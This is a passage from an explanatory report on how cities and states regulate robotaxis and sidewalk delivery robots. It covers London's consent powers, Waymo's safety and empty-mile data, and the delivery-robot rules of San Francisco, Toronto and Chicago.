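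TfL has said it will publish its own guidance on when it will consent, but it had given no date by October. Anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that the lack of guidance was why the government had missed its target. After two weeks of interviews with TfL insiders, companies and researchers, Kersley blamed the delay on infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology and a power struggle at City Hall.

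A company could legally apply before TfL issues its guidance. Once the DVSA asked for consent, TfL would have six weeks to answer, and if it didn't, the company would have its consent. But a refusal ends the application, and the act provides no specific right of appeal, so a company probably does better to wait until it knows what TfL wants. TfL can therefore delay an application by not saying what it wants.

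TfL's power also ends when a service launches. Only the DVSA can vary, suspend or withdraw a permit. If a hundred robotaxis blocked London's junctions during a blackout, TfL would have to ask the DVSA to act, much as San Francisco's mayor had to ask Waymo or the state. TfL has no say over testing without passengers either. Companies can test this way on any public road if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and someone is ready to take control. The government encourages them to work with local authorities, but its code of practice isn't legally binding.

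In October 2026, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) called for the government to give permit powers to TfL, which already licenses the city's taxis and minicabs. The committee also wants TfL to be able to withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes once the full act is in force in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, was also seeking more powers. Andy Lord, who heads TfL, had warned the committee in March that the national department could end up with more authority over autonomous vehicles than TfL, as reported in *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*.

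The transport department has no plans to change the roles. Connick (2026), a department official, defended national permits on the grounds of consistency and expertise in a letter to the committee, *Automated passenger services permitting in London*. Those are good reasons to judge the software nationally, but they don't explain why the DVSA should decide how many robotaxis London's streets can take. A fleet cap would not require TfL to judge any software. Connick also wrote that the department would review the framework as services grow.

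### What waiting costs and what it can buy

If the cars are safer than the drivers they would replace, delaying them means more injuries. Nessen (2026) reported in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* that a Hunter College team that had retracted a critical report on Waymo put the company's injury crashes at 62% below those of New York's for-hire vehicles. London's committee reasonably doubted that results from American cities would carry over to London's more complex roads, but only driving in London can settle the question.

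Supervised trials show how often the human has to take over. They can't show what happens when hundreds of driverless cars ask for remote help at once, because the person in the front seat drives on instead. To learn about that risk, a city would need to let in a small driverless fleet or use evidence from places like San Francisco, where this has already happened. Cities that wait can learn from failures elsewhere without going through them.

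Delay also protects incumbents, including Uber, which backs a drivers' group that helped to stop Waymo's plans in New York. In London, Uber is selling rides in Wayve's self-driving cars, so it seems to object mainly to robotaxis on other companies' apps.

Riders with disabilities have reasons both to support robotaxis and to object to them. Rodney Stanford, of the American Council of the Blind of New York, argued that human drivers sometimes turn away blind passengers with service dogs, which a robotaxi would not do. The London committee pointed out that the vehicles in the city's trials were not wheelchair accessible, and that there would be no driver to help older or disabled passengers get in. Prior consent could matter most to these passengers, because TfL could refuse to agree to a service unless some of its cars took wheelchairs. Ohio's cities can't set that condition for Uber or Lyft.

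A company is most willing to accept such terms before it launches. Afterwards, customers would resent losing the service, and officials would have to justify taking it away. But a city gets terms only if it asks for ones the company could accept. Waymo could pay a fee, limit its fleet, share data or buy accessible vehicles and still run a robotaxi business. It could not do so if it had to keep a driver in every car indefinitely, as Minneapolis proposed, and an outright ban leaves no terms to negotiate.

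Cities could also allow robotaxis while reducing drivers' losses. London's committee wants TfL to seek funding and a fair transition for taxi and minicab drivers. New York could charge robotaxis for each ride and put the money toward medallion debts. Hochul's $1 million entry fee would have been too small to help drivers much, but it established that a state could charge for access.

How much a city gains from waiting also depends on what it does in the meantime. St. Paul has at least assigned someone to study the question. New York City can no longer use a permit to require reports from Waymo, and Tesla, which needs no permit, doesn't have to report to the city either.

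## What robotaxis have done to safety, traffic, transit and drivers' work

St. Paul's planning commission has to advise on safety and worker protections, and it will find far more evidence on safety. Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver, so researchers can calculate how often they crash. On traffic, California requires robotaxi companies to report the miles their cars drive without passengers. The effects on transit and drivers' earnings are harder to measure, because no filing records which riders would otherwise have taken a bus or an Uber.

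### Comparing a robotaxi with human drivers

Robotaxi companies report far more of their crashes than people do. NHTSA's Standing General Order has required them to report crashes since 2021, and until June 2025 it covered any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside entering a parking lot. But about half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, never reach the police, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an announcement from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Comparing the raw counts would therefore make Waymo look much worse than it is.

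Waymo publishes its own comparison, which tries to put both sides on the same footing:

1. It counts only the more serious crashes, in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off, whoever was at fault.
2. It takes police-reported crashes and total miles for human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. It raises the human injury count, on an estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.
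4. It weights the human rate toward the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes.
5. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average police-reported crash has 1.8 vehicles in it, so setting Waymo's crashed vehicles against a count of human crashes would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad.

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. It had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. It had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The human rate includes a correction for unreported crashes, which is the most debatable step in the comparison because it applies a national estimate to individual cities. Without it, the human rate would drop to about 2.6, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

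The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. The most recent, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary reports 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo attributes the intersection result largely to its cars detecting and responding to drivers who run red lights.

### Checks from outside the company

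Insurance Institute researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) handled unreported crashes differently in *Rise of the machines*. They read the federal crash reports that robotaxi companies had filed between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They excluded about a quarter of the 977 incidents, mostly because the software wasn't driving, the car wasn't on a public road, or nothing that counts as a crash had happened. They judged 22% of the remaining 736 serious enough to report to the police.

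TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported that Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the counted crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

Waymo's rate was 76% below the human one in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and only 35% below in San Francisco, and it was 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports on its own page that its injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90% below the human rate. The two San Francisco figures measure different kinds of crash over different years, but some of the gap probably arises because the Institute compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo compares itself with drivers on the dense streets where its cars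 spend most of their time.

The Institute relies on narratives that the companies write, which is a weakness of its method. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort a larger set of the same federal reports. A data field listed a police agency in 512 of them, but the model rated 240 of these crashes too minor to report, almost always because the narrative never mentioned the police. Human readers who rely on the narratives could make the same mistake, which would make Waymo look safer than it is. But even if the Institute had missed as many Waymo crashes as it counted, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human rate.

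Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police reports or federal filings. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers generate. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have automatic safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come mainly from running a modern fleet. People make liability claims against whoever they think caused the harm, so claims are a closer measure of blame than crash counts.

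Other drivers cause many of Waymo's remaining crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes across all the robotaxi companies, another vehicle hit the robotaxi about eight times as often as the robotaxi hit another vehicle.

### What the crash rates don't cover

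At the human crash rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had about three. Because that count is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average over the same distance runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. The true reduction is therefore probably between 85% and 99%, which is impressive but much less precise than the 95% on Waymo's page.

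Interstates and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but both Waymo's comparison and the Institute's exclude those roads. Neither therefore covers the driving that led California's DMV to bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026. The cities in Waymo's comparison also get very little snow, unlike Minneapolis.

These results also cover only one company, Waymo. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis had a crash record four to eight times worse than that of human drivers, but that estimate is rougher because only Waymo publishes the mileage needed for a proper comparison. No federal rule requires companies to publish it. The Insurance Institute's president, David Harkey, said the current data would not allow continuous monitoring if robotaxis expanded widely, and Teoh and colleagues called their own method of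 reading every crash narrative unsustainable. A city negotiating with a company other than Waymo would do well to ask for its mileage first.

Many of the cars are also empty when they crash, with nobody inside to hurt. Jang found no passenger aboard in 52% of driverless crashes. Among crashes severe enough to compare, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only robotaxis with a passenger, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Whether a robotaxi has a passenger makes no difference to the people it hits, so empty cars don't distort the results for pedestrians and cyclists.

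### The Hunter College retraction

Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner, leads a transportation research program at Hunter College. In July 2026 his team and Open Plans, which campaigns for more livable streets, published a report comparing Waymo with New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts rather than with the average motorist. That comparison is sensible because robotaxis would mostly replace taxi and ride-hail drivers. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, reported the main finding that Waymo had crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times the rate of New York's for-hire vehicles.

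The finding rested on very few crashes. Waymo had three in about 220 million miles nationwide, and the for-hire fleet had 16 in 1.75 billion miles. The report's confidence intervals overlapped, and it acknowledged that the two rates might be the same. Open Plans' press release, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, still warned of more serious crashes than with professional drivers. In one of Waymo's three crashes, an empty Waymo was stopped at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla traveling at 98 miles an hour hit the line of cars, and one of those cars bumped the Waymo. Miller (2026) pointed out in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that this crash made up a third of the case against the company.

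The larger problem, as City Journal explained in an opinion piece favorable to robotaxis, was that the two figures were based on different definitions of a serious crash. The for-hire figure came from the city's taxi regulator, which records only "critical" injuries, those that threaten life or are likely to cause long-term impairment. The citywide figure for all drivers also included concussions and fractures. As a result, there were about 13 serious crashes for every fatal one citywide, but 15 of the for-hire fleet's 16 serious crashes were fatal. If for-hire drivers had the citywide ratio, they would have had about 190 serious crashes, and Waymo's rate would be roughly an eighth of theirs.

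Waymo also pointed out flaws in the analysis, and the researchers retracted it, citing discrepancies in the city agencies' data and definitions. Their revised version, published a few weeks after the first, put Waymo's injury crashes 62% below those of New York's for-hire vehicles and its serious or fatal crashes 87% below. The second figure is very close to City Journal's rough correction. Schwartz told Nessen that "maybe it's not as bad as we made it sound", though he still saw problems. The revised summary, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, calls Waymo's safety record encouraging but says definite conclusions require more miles in more conditions.

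Even the corrected figure compares Waymo's driving in other cities with other people's driving in New York, so it isn't a forecast for New York. Nobody can say much yet based on deaths alone. New York's for-hire fleet had 15 fatal crashes in 1.75 billion miles, a rate that would produce about two in Waymo's 220 million miles. Waymo had two, and neither was blamed on its car.

The episode is still fairly good evidence for the value of public data. Waymo publishes its mileage, which allowed the researchers to make their claim and critics to rebut it within weeks. Schwartz still worries about the other firms, and wondered whether ten companies competing for New York riders would all keep to the speed limit as Waymo does.

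### Empty miles

Every three months, Waymo reports to California's utilities commission how far its cars drove while waiting for a request, while going to a pick-up and while carrying a passenger. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, added up 86 million miles from these filings, covering August 2023 to December 2025. Passengers were aboard for about 54% of those miles. The share rose from 36% in the first month and leveled off at 55% to 57% from the middle of 2025.

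The share of empty miles has fallen slightly since. According to filings collected by Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxi data, about 41% of Waymo's miles in California were empty between April and June 2026. Cars drove about 15% of all miles on the way to pick-ups and 26% while waiting or repositioning. A bigger fleet shortens the drive to the next passenger, because a car is more likely to be nearby, but the share of miles spent waiting showed no clear trend through 2025. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, 56.7% of California miles were empty in June 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut, on a service of only about 13,000 rides a month.

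Human ride-hail drivers also cover many of their miles without passengers. Abdelhalim cites an estimate of more than 40% for Uber and Lyft. The share is lower in New York, at 33%, because the city is so dense, but yellow cabs that cruise for passengers there drive empty 59% of the time. If robotaxis in New York drove empty as much as Waymo's do in California, replacing Ubers with them would add traffic, while replacing yellow cabs would reduce it.

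The Hunter team kept its traffic findings after the safety retraction. By its figures, a Waymo drives 0.71 empty miles for each passenger mile, compared with 0.49 for New York's Ubers and Lyfts, so carrying a passenger the same distance takes 14.8% more driving. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported the team's estimate that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 vehicle-miles a day if they replaced no existing trips.

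Waymo's cars in California spend about 58% of their empty time parked, but in New York, where free curb space is scarce, they might circle instead. The team calculated that each 1% drop in parked time would raise empty driving by 1.5%. City Journal replied that Manhattan's density would cut empty miles, because the next passenger is rarely far away. Both arguments are plausible, so California's 41% is a poor guide to New York.

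Waymo owns its cars and pays for the driving, so it has good reason to reduce empty miles, as it says. But its incentive is weaker than a human driver's. An Uber driver circling the block loses working time as well as fuel, while Waymo pays only to run the car. If that costs less than parking, the company saves money by keeping the car moving.

### How much traffic 100 rides add

If 40% of a robotaxi's miles are empty, a 3-mile ride takes 5 vehicle-miles, 2 of them empty. The effect on traffic depends on what the passengers would have done without the robotaxi. The mix of alternatives in this table is illustrative and not based on a survey.

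| Without the robotaxi, the rider would have... | Rides | Vehicle-miles replaced per ride | Extra vehicle-miles per ride | Extra vehicle-miles in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taken an identical ride-hail trip | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| driven a private car 3 miles | 20 | 3 | 2 | 40 |
| taken transit, walked or not traveled | 30 | 0 | 5 | 150 |
| Total | 100 | | | 190 |

The 100 rides take 500 vehicle-miles and replace 310, so traffic from these trips grows by 190 vehicle-miles, or 61%. Almost four-fifths of the increase comes from the 30 riders who would not otherwise have been in a car. Parking rules and better dispatching can reduce the empty miles, but even if Waymo eliminated them, those 30 rides would add 90 vehicle-miles.

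The same mix affects safety, because every robotaxi mile carries some risk. Streetsblog NYC (2026) objected in April that, despite its low crash rates, Waymo had not replaced the dangerous car trips. Anthony Perez, a policy manager at Waymo, replied that the company wants people to switch from their personal cars to its service. At Waymo's published rates, the 500 robotaxi miles in the example would still involve about 71% fewer injury crashes than the 310 miles they replace, so the extra traffic offsets only a modest part of the safety gain. But this assumes that most riders would otherwise have travelled in human-driven cars. A ride that replaces a train trip or a walk adds a small crash risk without removing a car trip.

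### What ride-hailing did to San Francisco's streets

Cities had the same experience with Uber and Lyft, which were supposed to relieve congestion. Erhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Do Transportation Network Companies Decrease or Increase Congestion?*, found that the hours San Francisco drivers lost to delay on weekdays rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016. They estimated with a traffic model that delay would have risen by 22% without the two services, as the city's population and employment grew. Ride-hailing therefore accounted for roughly two-thirds of the increase, though the exact share is uncertain because the 22% comes from a simulation.

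Robotaxis may well be adding less delay per ride so far, because some of their trips replace Uber and Lyft trips that were already on the road. The California filings aren't enough to tell. They give Waymo's miles, about 309,000 a day statewide in spring 2026, but delay depends on which streets the cars use and when. A mile on Market Street at 5 p.m. causes much more delay than a mile in a suburb at midnight. Abdelhalim describes the public filings as highly redacted because of the companies' confidentiality claims. The monthly totals are public, but most of the detail a city would need to repeat the 2019 study isn't. The state has the authority to require that detail and could publish more of it, or at least share it with the cities.

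Average mileage also doesn't reflect the days when the cars stop altogether, as they did in the blackout of December 2025. A few hours of stopped cars barely change a monthly total but can delay thousands of people.

### Transit

There is much less evidence on how robotaxis affect transit ridership, and the best precedent again comes from ride-hailing. *Do Transportation Network Companies Increase or Decrease Transit Ridership?* (Erhardt et al., 2022) estimated that Uber and Lyft cut San Francisco's bus ridership by about 10% between 2010 and 2015.

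Robotaxis and buses compete for similar trips. Waymo's average ride in California was about 3.9 miles in spring 2026, a distance that many people cover by bus. Waymo gave about 46,000 rides a day in the state that spring, with an average of about 1.6 passengers each. If a tenth of those rides replaced transit trips, agencies would lose about 7,300 fares a day. That is a small loss across the Bay Area and Los Angeles, but it would be concentrated where and when robotaxis are busiest. Agencies save almost nothing when a few passengers leave, since the bus still has to run. If they respond by running fewer buses, passengers who can't afford a robotaxi wait longer.

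Robotaxis also block buses, and nobody has a good total for the delays. The immobilization reports that California now requires leave out cars that wait and eventually drive on, though these can hold up a bus too.

Robotaxis could also bring passengers to transit by taking people to stations that are too far to walk to. In 2026, Waymo announced a rewards program, starting in the Bay Area, that gives riders credit when they connect a Waymo ride with public transit and pay with a Visa card. These trips add transit passengers if the riders used to drive the whole way, but take passengers from connecting buses if the riders used to reach the station by bus. Waymo could survey a sample of riders about how they used to travel, and cities could require such a survey in exchange for pick-up space at stations.

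### Drivers

Robotaxis are still few compared with the people who drive for a living. Waymo had more than 3,500 vehicles nationwide in July 2026, while New York City alone has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers, according to Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher. But a robotaxi can work most of the day and night. Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November, or about 130 per car. If a full-time driver completes two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, Waymo's weekly rides equal the work of about 6,000 full-time drivers. If half of those rides would otherwise have gone to human drivers, as in the illustrative mix, the loss is about 3,000 full-time jobs, most of them in California.

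Few of the driving jobs lost to robotaxis would appear in a layoff count. Ride-hail drivers are paid by the trip, so when there are fewer trips to share, they wait longer between passengers and earn less per hour, and some eventually stop driving. The *Robotaxi Open Letter*, from a drivers' union, argues that the union's region already has too many ride-hail cars, which would make any further loss of trips harder on drivers. It is not well established how much Waymo has reduced drivers' earnings in San Francisco or Phoenix. Fares, gasoline prices, the number of drivers and Uber's and Lyft's pay formulas changed over the same years, and the two companies hold most of the records that could separate these causes.

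Drivers worry less about the present size of the robotaxi fleet than about whether their job will survive. Bhairavi Desai, president of the Taxi Workers Alliance in New York, told Nessen that Uber's business model had threatened drivers' working conditions, while autonomous vehicles threaten "the idea of this job at all".

Robotaxis create work for people who monitor test cars, advise stuck cars remotely, answer emergency lines, and clean, charge and retrieve vehicles. A contractor, Transdev, has handled Waymo's test drivers, but their work in a given city mostly ends when the service goes driverless. The remote jobs can be in another city. An agent in Michigan, for example, gave a Waymo in Austin the wrong answer about a school bus. If Philip Koopman's estimate of a few dozen remote assistants is right, remote assistance replaces very few of the driving jobs. All the new jobs together seem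 unlikely to come close to replacing them, since saving on labor is much of the reason to build a robotaxi.

### Driverless trucks

Truck drivers may lose work too. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026) reports that driverless trucks are moving quickly from testing to deployment while states write the rules without federal regulations to guide them. The companies argue that the trucks will save lives and ease a driver shortage, while critics say they are dangerous and will take jobs.

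Waymo's safety record offers only limited support for the safety of driverless trucks. It comes from passenger cars on city streets, and the safety comparison excludes freeways, where long-distance trucks spend most of their time. Those trucks also weigh many times more than cars and take much longer to stop. A trucking company would have to build its own safety record, and outsiders could check it only if the company published its mileage.

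If carriers really are short of drivers, the first driverless trucks would haul loads that nobody was available to take. But a shortage also gives drivers the power to ask for better pay, and they would lose some of that power before any of them lost a job. Drivers on long freeway routes would probably be affected first, because local deliveries involve city streets and loading docks, which are harder to automate.

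In April 2026 the California DMV adopted rules that opened the way for driverless trucks and tightened its control over robotaxis. The Teamsters' California organization sued the department over the rules in August. Drivers' unions had spent two years asking the Legislature to let cities decide about robotaxis. A city veto was not a realistic remedy for trucks that cross dozens of cities in a day, so the union challenged the state's rules directly.

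## Delivery robots on public sidewalks

Many American states have decided on their cities' behalf that delivery robots may use the sidewalk. The main argument for this kind of preemption is that vehicles crossing borders need uniform rules. This makes sense for a driverless truck, which may cross dozens of cities in a day, but it hardly applies to a delivery robot, which usually stays within a mile or so of the restaurant that loaded it.

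### How a delivery works

A customer orders food through an app such as Uber Eats or DoorDash. A robot, typically a wheeled box about the size of a picnic cooler, drives to the restaurant, where staff load it, and then takes the sidewalk to the customer. ABC7 News' *Your future delivery order in SF might be dropped off* reported that the robot maker Serve Robotics has about 2,000 of them in seven American cities, and that they can travel up to 11 miles an hour.

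The companies differ in how much their robots rely on people. Serve's robots routinely drive themselves, and staff can step in remotely when one gets into trouble. WBEZ (2026) reported that staff at Coco Robotics, Serve's main rival in Chicago and Los Angeles, always monitor its robots remotely. Tiny Mile, a Toronto company, had people steer its robots over a phone network.

Serve spun out of the Uber-owned delivery company Postmates in 2021. In Los Angeles, it grew from two neighborhoods in 2023 to 40, with more than 500 robots, according to the Miami Herald's *Los Angeles neighborhoods see influx of 500 delivery bots*.

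### Laws that treat robots as pedestrians

Virginia passed the first state law on these robots in 2017, and Starship Technologies, which makes them, helped legislators draft it. As passed, the law covered robots that weighed up to 50 pounds without cargo and traveled at up to 10 miles an hour. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows 550 pounds and 12 miles an hour on sidewalks. A robot at Pennsylvania's limits would hit a person with about 16 times the energy of one at Virginia's original limits, and it could pass pedestrians at more than four times their walking speed.

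Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021) described laws that give the robots much the same standing as people on foot. Under such a law, a company can start operating without the city permission it might otherwise need to put a commercial vehicle on the sidewalk. Florida's law allows robots on sidewalks throughout the state but lets municipalities add requirements, according to Caplin News' *‘It’s kind of adorable’*. A Florida city can therefore regulate how the robots operate but has little power to keep them off its sidewalks.

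Weight and speed limits address collisions but not robots that stop in the wrong place, which many people who use wheelchairs worry about.

### What the robots cost other people on the sidewalk

The University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of Starship robots after a student who uses a wheelchair tweeted that one had partially blocked a curb ramp, Axios reported. Wheelchair users need the ramp to get out of the road, while a pedestrian who can step onto the curb would lose a second or two.

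The AODA Alliance, a disability-rights group in Ontario, listed other dangers in *Important Victory! Toronto City Council Today Banned Robots from Sidewalks* (2021). Blind people may not know that a robot is heading toward them, and a robot brushing past could knock over someone with poor balance. The group also argued that police could not enforce a rule requiring a remote driver, since nobody on the street can tell whether a robot has a driver or whether that driver is watching several robots at once.

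Documented injuries are few, and the records are poor. An AI-written entry in a database run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone among the harms in Los Angeles (OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026)). The entry is weaker evidence than an accident report. In Chicago, opponents of the robots had collected about 850 incident reports through a petition, according to a news explainer reposted on longform.social. Anyone could file a report, and people who dislike the robots are more likely to do so. The city's permit requires companies to report injuries, according to CBS News, but this doesn't cover people who had to step into the road to get past a robot. These records give no rate per mile, so the robots can't be compared with the couriers' cars and bicycles they replace.

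In March 2026, robots smashed two Chicago bus shelters within seven days, Government Technology reported. On August 31, a group of Coco robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk as they left their station for the day. The company said a deployment error had made several of them reroute at once (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). Waymo's cars had caused a similar but larger blockage during San Francisco's blackout.

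The robots also film the people they pass. In October 2026, two class-action lawsuits in Chicago accused Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, such as measurements of a face (CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026)). Illinois's biometric privacy law lets individuals sue a company that collects their data without written consent. Passersby have no chance to give that consent, so even a modest award for each plaintiff could cost the companies more than any sidewalk fine. The lawsuits do not show that the robots identify anyone, and the companies may be able to prove that they don't.

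### The case for robots

Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, asks why anyone should move "two-pound burritos in two-ton cars". A Serve spokesperson told Axios in *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) that cars handle about 90% of deliveries over the last stretch to the customer, and that replacing them would make streets safer and cut congestion and emissions.

This argument is stronger than the similar one for robotaxis, because a sidewalk robot adds no car to the road even when empty. If the 90% figure is right, switching 100 existing orders to robots removes 90 car trips. Cheaper delivery will also attract orders from people who would otherwise have cooked or walked to the restaurant. If 30 of the 100 orders were new, the robots would still remove 63 car trips. The saving would be smaller in dense neighborhoods where couriers already ride bicycles.

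A car can do far more harm than a small robot, so using robots instead of cars for deliveries could be worthwhile if it prevents serious crashes on the road, even at the risk of a few more bruises on the sidewalk. But the benefits go to customers, restaurants and other road users, while the harm falls on pedestrians. Some of the money saved would otherwise go to couriers. Tiny Mile told Toronto's council that its deliveries cost $1 per kilometer, a price that would be hard for a person in a car to match.

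In April 2026, Coco began sharing what its robots detect with BlindSquare, a navigation app, so that blind users can learn of obstacles on their route (Gioino, 2026, *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*). The alerts could be useful for construction barriers and broken pavement, but they don't help a blind pedestrian without the app who meets a robot.

### San Francisco's cap of nine

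San Francisco could not keep Waymo off its streets, but it could decide what used its sidewalks. In 2017 Supervisor Norman Yee proposed banning delivery robots outright, then settled for a permit scheme that the Board of Supervisors approved in December. The San Francisco Public Works Code's *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks* allows the robots only for testing and prohibits ordinary commercial operation. Its main limits are:

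- three robots for each company and nine in the whole city;
- a top speed of 3 miles an hour;
- a human operator within 30 feet at all times;
- sidewalks in light-industrial zones, away from the streets with the most serious crashes, and wide enough to leave room for people with disabilities;
- a permit of 180 days, with at most two extensions of 90 days.

Companies must give the city their test data every month, including complaints, malfunctions and collisions. Each robot must carry a contact address and make a warning noise, and the company must be insured and agree to cover claims against the city. These rules address part of the AODA Alliance's objection about enforcement, because a person hit by a robot can find out whom to sue.

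The public can also object before a test starts. A company must post notices along its route for 20 days, and the city must hold a hearing. An objector can then pay $300 to appeal to the supervisors. The robots cannot run during the appeal, which may last up to 90 days. Residents who objected to Waymo permits had no comparable power.

Postmates received San Francisco's first permit in August 2019, for three robots in two neighborhoods on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 6:30 p.m. (Restaurant Dive, 2019). The city's application form, revised in January 2025, still limited each company to three robots (San Francisco Public Works, *Autonomous Delivery Device (ADD) on Sidewalks*, 2025). Serve, which grew out of the Postmates project, still hoped for a commercial launch in the city in 2026.

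The operator rule probably did more than the cap to keep the service from growing, because a company that pays someone to walk beside a robot could have that person carry the food instead. Minneapolis's proposed requirement for a human monitor would have had the same effect on robotaxis. San Francisco was at least explicit that it was permitting research, not a delivery business.

### Toronto's ban

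On November 15, 2021, Toronto's accessibility advisory committee, which includes members of the public, voted unanimously to ask the city council to prohibit sidewalk robots. Thirty-two days later, on December 17, the council banned them from sidewalks and cycle lanes until Ontario had a provincial pilot scheme (Carey, 2021, *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots*). The committee gave people who expected the robots to cause them problems a formal way to object.

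Ontario planned to let municipalities test delivery robots for up to ten years, at speeds of up to 10 kilometers an hour. *Micro-Mobility Utility Devices*, by CNIB, a Canadian organization for blind people, described the plan as still in development. Toronto's temporary ban therefore remained in place. Ottawa barred the robots in February 2022, after residents saw Tiny Mile's pink ones in the city.

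Tiny Mile planned to run 200 robots by 2023. It instead raised $10 million, entered the American market in spring 2022, and was delivering in Charlotte and Miami by January 2023, according to Global Miami Magazine's *Miami’s Newest Friendly Neighborhood Cyborg Comes from Canada*. The company later stopped delivering in Charlotte.

Toronto has remained open to delivery robots despite banning them from sidewalks. In 2022 the city let Tiny Mile demonstrate one in a transportation trial. Magna, a car-parts manufacturer, later began testing larger robots on the city's roads, where the ban doesn't apply (Chong, in *Self-driving delivery bots are hitting the streets of Toronto*). In February 2026, a post on the UrbanToronto forum linked to a city survey about using robots on sidewalks.

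### Chicago's pilot

Chicago's council approved a pilot in 2022, before any robots arrived. The city's business department issues the two-year permits and manages the terms jointly with the transportation department. Coco's robots appeared in two wards in late 2024, and Serve brought 50 more to the North and West Sides in September 2025.

Most residents had no reason to follow the 2022 vote, and their objections came three years later. Josh Robertson, of Lincoln Park, thought the first robot he saw was futuristic, but he began to have doubts when his family had to step out of a robot's way. He started a petition to pause the service, which had more than 3,700 signatures after the bus-shelter crashes, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (2026). In one ward survey, 83.7% of respondents strongly opposed expansion, though people with complaints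 are the most likely to answer. Alderman Bill Conway, whose ward had hosted the first robots, told Axios that his office had received only a handful of questions.

The objections had some effect. Alderman Daniel La Spata refused to let the companies expand in the 1st Ward. After the crash, Serve changed how its robots behave near bus shelters, Kashani said in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. The fix was quick and sensible, but Serve learned of the danger by breaking a shelter in public and could perhaps have found it in testing.

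Mayor Brandon Johnson said there was "clearly a need for these forms of deliveries" and presented the pilot as a way to find out what needed improving. About 100 robots were operating in Chicago that spring. In December 2026, Serve expanded to Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield on the South Side, which have more than 48,000 residents (CBS News, *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*, 2026).

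The pilot ends in May 2027, and the robots have to leave unless the council acts, whereas in a Florida city they stay if the city does nothing. The companies therefore need to win a vote from aldermen who have now heard from their constituents. Expanding in the last months of the pilot may help the companies win that vote, because each new neighborhood adds customers and restaurants who would miss the service.

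### New proposals in 2026

Miami-Dade County, Florida, is considering speed limits for delivery robots and restrictions on where they may travel and idle (Cabrera, 2026, *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County*). Local governments in Florida can probably still make rules like these, and limits on idling would directly address blocked ramps.

In May, San Jose officials were considering whether to let DoorDash's robot, Dot, use bike lanes (ABC7 News, *San Jose cyclists may soon have to share bike lanes*, 2026). That would help pedestrians, but some cyclists objected that their lanes already have enough obstacles.

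In Britain, the walking charity Living Streets called in October for a ban on sidewalk robots as trials spread to London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026).

### What caps, fees and pilots changed

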